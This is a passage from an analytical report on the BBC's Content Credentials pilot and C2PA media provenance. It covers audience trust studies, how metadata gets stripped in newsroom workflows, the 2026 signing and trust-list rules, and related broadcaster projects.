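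The labels helped people spot deception. When the provenance showed that someone had combined several pictures into a misleading one, trust fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale. For posts that showed what they claimed to show, a normal label raised trust by 0.19 in the mixed feeds and made no significant difference in the others. But an incomplete record lowered trust in these posts by 0.53, and an invalid one by 1.14. People also became less likely to believe true claims.

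The result for incomplete records comes from a single news article, so its exact size means little. It is easier to generalise from participants' confusion, because they thought a problem with the record meant something was wrong with the picture. One participant wanted the researchers to replace "incomplete credentials" with something "more condemning", such as "unreliable source". But a record can be incomplete just because someone edited the picture in software that does not support C2PA.

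False alarms of this kind were unlikely on the BBC's own page, because the BBC served its signed files there unaltered. The risk is greater on other websites, which might compress the cemetery video and leave the old record attached. A validator could then mark a genuine BBC video as invalid. By Feng and colleagues' figures, that warning would lower trust by about six times as much as a normal label had raised it.

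Labelling a picture can also raise trust in things that the record does not cover. In the experiment by Forstner and colleagues, every type of label made people trust the article more, but none significantly raised trust in the picture itself. The researchers call this a halo effect. What a record shows is also easily confused with whether an image is trustworthy. The researchers accepted "how trustworthy the image is" as a correct reading of the labels, although a signed record cannot establish that.

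In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) call for research into how to display provenance data without encouraging people to rely on it too much. They also worry that people will dismiss authentic pictures that carry no record. In the TV 2 test, 81% of people thought the information made it easier to tell real from fake, but they were judging their own ability, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest they may have overestimated it.

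None of these studies compared how readers respond to strong and weak checks, which would be the most useful experiment for BBC Verify. One group might see that journalists had matched the cemetery to satellite images and searched for earlier copies of the video, while another saw only that they had spoken to the person who sent it. If both groups trusted the video equally, readers would be responding to the presence of the panel rather than to the checks it listed.

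## Obstacles to wider use and the BBC's plans for scaling, 2024 to 2026

Researchers in the audience experiments put the label on the screen themselves, but a newsroom has to preserve the provenance record through every program and website that handles the picture. The pilot avoided most of this work by signing a few files just before publication and serving them unaltered. A year later, *Content Credentials breaks through but can it achieve industrial scale?* (Pennington, 2025) quoted Charlie Halford, a principal research engineer at the BBC, as saying the technology was "still in trial phase at the BBC".

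### From an agency camera to a BBC page

If an agency photographer takes a picture with a camera that signs its photographs, then crops it in Photoshop, which supports C2PA, the new manifest carries Adobe's certificate instead of the agency's. Armstrong (2025) listed this among the problems the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada had with Adobe's software. In its tests, the manifest also sometimes described edits by Firefly, Adobe's AI image generator, only as "Other edits". CBC/Radio-Canada built its own tool to sign pictures again as they left its image library.

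The picture then reaches the BBC, where an older image library might strip the record, a common fault according to Kaptur. If the record survives, a picture editor may trim the photograph in a program that does not support C2PA, and the hash will no longer match. The content management system makes copies for different screens, and the delivery network, which sends those copies to readers, may compress them again or leave out the manifest. The IPTC says that publishers can set most delivery networks to keep metadata, but the BBC would still have to sign every resized copy again.

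Little metadata of any kind survives this process. IPTC scans news websites monthly, and its *About Metawatch* reports that 89.3% of the editorial images sampled in September 2026 had no embedded metadata, not even a photographer's name. A 2018 survey by the watermarking company Imatag had put the figure at 80%. In November 2026, 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 publishers, or about 40 images, had C2PA data, according to IPTC's *Metawatch*.

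Judging by the July scan, newsrooms had signed few of those pictures. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* lists 15 signed images from that month: six with certificates from OpenAI, four from the IPTC itself, three from Adobe and two from the design company Canva. A reader looking for signed pictures on news websites was therefore more likely to find the output of an AI tool than a photograph signed by a newsroom. Two of the 15 failed validation, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the file had changed after signing, which usually happens when a delivery network compresses it.

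### Finding a lost record

C2PA's designers deliberately made the record removable because many tools and platforms have legitimate reasons to delete metadata. To make a lost record recoverable, a publisher can keep a copy of the manifest in an online registry, where software can find it from the picture alone by using a fingerprint or a watermark. A fingerprint is a code computed from how the picture looks, so a cropped or recoloured copy still gives a close match. A watermark is an invisible identifier that software embeds in the pixels. Parnall and Halford (2025), in *Content Credentials*, reported that a project led by the BBC and ITN had tested both techniques and shown they could restore stripped records.

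For example, somebody might post a screenshot of the BBC's flood picture. The screenshot is a new file, so the original hash would not match it, but a validator could compute a fingerprint, find the match in the registry and display the BBC's caption. However, a fingerprint that tolerates small changes detects tampering less reliably than a hash. If a forger painted a body into the water before taking the screenshot, the fingerprint might still match, and the BBC's record would appear beside a doctored picture. The IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original so that people can compare the two pictures, but they would have to look closely.

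Companies keep watermarking algorithms secret because forgers could otherwise learn to remove the marks, so a newsroom has to buy a commercial system. Somebody also has to maintain the registry of these systems, and the standard requires a validator to query every registered system to find out whether a picture contains a mark. Adobe's open watermark, TrustMark, could point validators to the right system, but the standard does not yet include that arrangement. Because TrustMark's design is public, it protects only against accidental loss.

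### Cost, custom software and coordinates

Recovering lost credentials would matter less if every program preserved them. Halford told Pennington that making each editing step compliant "would be a large cost at the moment", because few suppliers had added support for C2PA. He hoped that most editing products would eventually support it without the BBC paying for it. Until then, the BBC was looking for the workflows where credentials would be most valuable to audiences.

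Some of the software was the BBC's own, so waiting for suppliers could not solve the whole problem. "The only person who's going to be able to change that is us," Halford said of that software.

By autumn 2026 his hope had partly come true, though suppliers had made more progress with still pictures than with television news. Blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) announced full support in Fotoware's image-library software, and Adobe's video editor, Premiere, also supported the standard. But Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese report on a provenance summit in Tokyo that October, found that specialist news-editing programs still did not. Broadcasters' video servers and encoders would also need to support it.

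ITN, which produces television news for British commercial channels, was also worried about the expense. Tami Hoffman, its director of news distribution and commercial innovation, told Pennington that C2PA would need a lot of money up front for hardware and more to build it into a whole newsroom's workflow. "This is holding a lot of newsrooms back," she said. She added that the system relies on the good faith of everyone who handles the material. The IPTC says the certificate itself costs between hundreds and low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that most of the cost comes from connecting the signing system to the newsroom.

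A complete record can also endanger a source or camera crew in a war zone, because a phone or camera may write its exact GPS position into the file. Halford said the BBC would not always want to share such coordinates, and that an editor would have to decide each time what to remove. Across a newsroom, those decisions add staff time to the cost of the software.

C2PA allows a publisher to redact parts of an earlier record, but the IPTC says many tools do not yet support this well. In the meantime, it recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher deletes all existing C2PA data at publication and signs a new manifest containing only what it is willing to vouch for.

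This protects the source but also removes the evidence from the camera. Readers of the flood picture would have to rely on the BBC's statement of where it came from, much as they did with the pilot's phone videos. The safest current way to publish a professional photograph therefore loses the glass-to-glass record that cameras and editing programs were supposed to provide.

### The 2026 trust rules and the second signature

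In 2024 the BBC signed its manifests in its own name. A newsroom that did the same today would produce manifests that up-to-date validators would not mark as trusted.

According to Kaptur, an organisation could previously join an interim trust list by doing little more than emailing its certificate to the Content Authenticity Initiative. That list has accepted no new certificates since 1 January 2026, according to the Initiative's *Trust lists*. A camera, program or signing service must now pass C2PA's conformance programme before it can get a certificate linked to the official list, and the signature on the manifest identifies only that tool.

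The publisher's identity goes in a second signature, called a CAWG Identity Assertion after the Creator Assertions Working Group, which wrote its specification. The publisher makes this signature with a separate certificate, and the IPTC's list of verified publishers now tells validators which of those certificates to accept. The IPTC says that version 2.0 of the C2PA standard removed identity from the core record in early 2025. (That date must be wrong, or refer to a later step, because the BBC's engineers had already cited version 2.0 in 2024.)

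The change matters because the BBC's original worry was impostors. A forger could put a BBC logo on a fake video and export it from an approved editing program, which would give it a valid signature from the program's maker. The fake would lack only the BBC's identity assertion, so a validator that displayed the tool's signature and ignored the publisher's would make it look trustworthy. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs the IPTC's provenance committee, told a summit in Toronto in April 2026 that "C2PA alone is insufficient". That July, the IPTC knew of only one commercial signing product with built-in support for both signatures, made by a company called Trufo.

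To revive the pilot under these rules, the BBC could put its plugin through the conformance programme or send its files through an approved tool and add its identity there. It would also need a new certificate for the identity assertion. Truepic, which supplied the 2024 certificate, is not among the four authorities the IPTC endorsed in July 2026. BBC Verify's notes could still go into the manifest as assertions. A separate identity signature suits the team's work because it can show that the BBC vouches for footage it did not film, such as the Haiti video.

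It is unclear whether the 2024 files still validate. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that anything signed with a certificate on the interim list, while that certificate was valid, will always count as valid under the old rules. The checking tool on the Content Credentials website still uses that list, so the Haiti video should in principle pass there. But once a certificate expires, a validator needs a trusted timestamp to confirm that the file was signed before the expiry, and early versions of the standard did not require one. A newer validator that uses only the official list may also treat the signer as unknown.

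Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, warned in Toronto that systems built on early versions of C2PA no longer work with recent validators. Checking the BBC's Haiti file with a recent validator would test this, but by September 2026 the IPTC page that had presented the story as its BBC sample had a blank space where the link should be. An embedded preview may simply have failed to load.

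### From Salford to Suspilne

While the rules were changing, the BBC put most of its visible effort into helping the wider industry. In October 2024 it hosted 70 people from 30 organisations in Salford. *Origin media provenance summit* (Parnall and Halford, 2024) lists the three uses the BBC was then exploring: social media, fact-checking data and "reuniting" content found on other sites. The pilot had covered only the fact-checking data. Halford later told Pennington that reuniting meant linking a copied picture to its original context, particularly when someone had used it to tell a different story. This would need registries, fingerprints and platforms willing to show the result.

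In 2025 the BBC and ITN led an industry project called "Stamping Your Content", with partners including the Associated Press and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The group built an open-source tool that signs a file with a company's certificate at the moment of publication, and a plug-in that reads and checks the record. The IPTC called the stamping tool a proof of concept. Like the pilot, the tool avoided the editing chain by signing at the end, but other newsrooms could use it without copying the BBC's internal systems.

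For the same project, BBC engineers also tested a pre-release Sony PXW-Z300, which signs video as it records. Sony (2025) called it the first camcorder to do so. The engineers filmed Marc Cieslak, the BBC's AI correspondent, and used the AI model Aleph to put generated backgrounds behind him. The credentials then showed viewers that someone had modified the footage. The demonstration was useful, but the conditions were easy because the BBC controlled the camera, the edit and the player. Parnall and Halford still described integration with news workflows as "complex at scale" and gave no date for using the technology across BBC News.

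Two weeks later, at a summit in Bergen that the BBC helped organise, participants worked on problems Halford had raised in March. According to the IPTC, they discussed how to keep the record when some tools do not support it, when to sign, and how to protect sources. At the Toronto summit, CBC/Radio-Canada and Media Cluster Norway presented a framework, drawn up with more than 20 media organisations, that addresses some of these problems. It advises newsrooms to add their own signature at publication, so that later edits do not overwrite it, and to check outside material by hand before treating it as trusted. BBC Verify had done both in 2024. In Toronto, the BBC also presented designs for showing fact checks to audiences and marking AI-generated material in a video player. It co-organised another Bergen summit that September, listed in IPTC's *Media Provenance Summit Bergen 2026* (2026).

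The BBC's most practical project after the pilot was in Ukraine. In July 2026 the national broadcaster, Suspilne, launched a label that visitors to its website can click to see where a picture came from and whether anyone has edited it. CEETV's *BBC: Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026) reports that BBC engineers helped build the system, while BBC Media Action, the corporation's international charity, paid for two signing cameras and for services to transfer and process the photographs. SSL.com donated certificates for both the C2PA and CAWG signatures, so the design, unlike the BBC's own pilot, fits the 2026 rules.

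The launch was a beta test on images, with audio and video to follow. Two cameras can produce only a small part of a national broadcaster's pictures. The project shows that a newsroom can run such a system in wartime, but it had donated certificates and support from Britain's Foreign Office. A newsroom without those subsidies would still face the costs Hoffman described.

France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, started with an easier task. It signs each daily news broadcast as a single video file, using a certificate on the IPTC's publisher list. Because it signs the finished programme, it does not need every camera and editing program to support C2PA. Viewers can confirm that the bulletin came from France Télévisions, which is close to what the BBC first wanted from Project Origin. However, the signature contains no information about how journalists checked the footage, and a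 30-second clip cut from the bulletin would not match the record.

Pennington wrote in March 2025 that no broadcaster had yet implemented C2PA. The IPTC reported from the Tokyo summit that, by October 2026, a Japanese broadcaster had been using it in production for a year.

### What the BBC publishes with credentials now

The BBC does not appear to sign its everyday news pictures. On 1 October 2026 the IPTC scanned the lead images of 20 recent articles in the BBC's UK news feed, and IPTC's *BBC News* shows no C2PA record and no caption, credit or copyright metadata in any of them. All 20 came through the delivery network Akamai. The scan cannot establish whether the BBC never added the data or something stripped it before delivery.

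Twenty pictures are too few to rule out occasional signing. If the BBC signed one lead image in ten, a random sample of 20 would contain no signed images about one time in eight. The scan also left out video and pictures lower down the page, where BBC Verify's material may appear. A UK feed would probably not have included a story like the Haiti jailbreak.

The IPTC's July 2026 list of public implementations includes France Télévisions but not the BBC. The omission is weak evidence that the pilot had ended, because the IPTC presented the list as a selection and BBC Verify could still have been signing occasional items. Credentials probably never became routine at BBC News, and their use may have stopped altogether.

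The BBC has also continued to test ways of explaining its work to readers that do not use cryptography. The BBC (2025) described a trial of a label headed "How we used AI" on its live sports pages, with details in a drop-down. The format resembles the pilot's "how we verified this" panel, but the BBC does not mention Content Credentials in its description of the trial.

### The 2024 promises about other platforms

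A Content Credentials record does not always stay with its image or video, although the BBC's *New technology to show why images and video are genuine* claimed on the day the pilot was announced that it "stays with the content wherever it goes". Pairing the files with watermarks or fingerprints would have made that claim more accurate.

Marcus made a narrower promise in 2024, that people could trace the information back if someone shared the media elsewhere. LinkedIn comes closest to fulfilling it. Its users see a small "cr" mark on pictures with valid credentials and can click it to see which tool made the file and whose certificate signed it. But LinkedIn strips the credentials from the copy it displays, so a user who downloads the picture cannot check them in a validator or pass them on.

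Other platforms use C2PA for different purposes. TikTok reads the data on upload to label AI-generated material, and YouTube uses it to identify video captured with a camera. Neither label would have applied to the BBC's cemetery video from Haiti, because it was not presented as AI-generated and its signed history began at the BBC rather than in a camera. Elsewhere on the web, readers generally see no credentials unless they install a browser extension or check the file with a validator.

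In March 2025 Halford hoped that Meta would adopt the technology and that X might follow. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined the committee too. The IPTC's examples of public implementations that month included no Meta or X service that displayed a news publisher's credentials.
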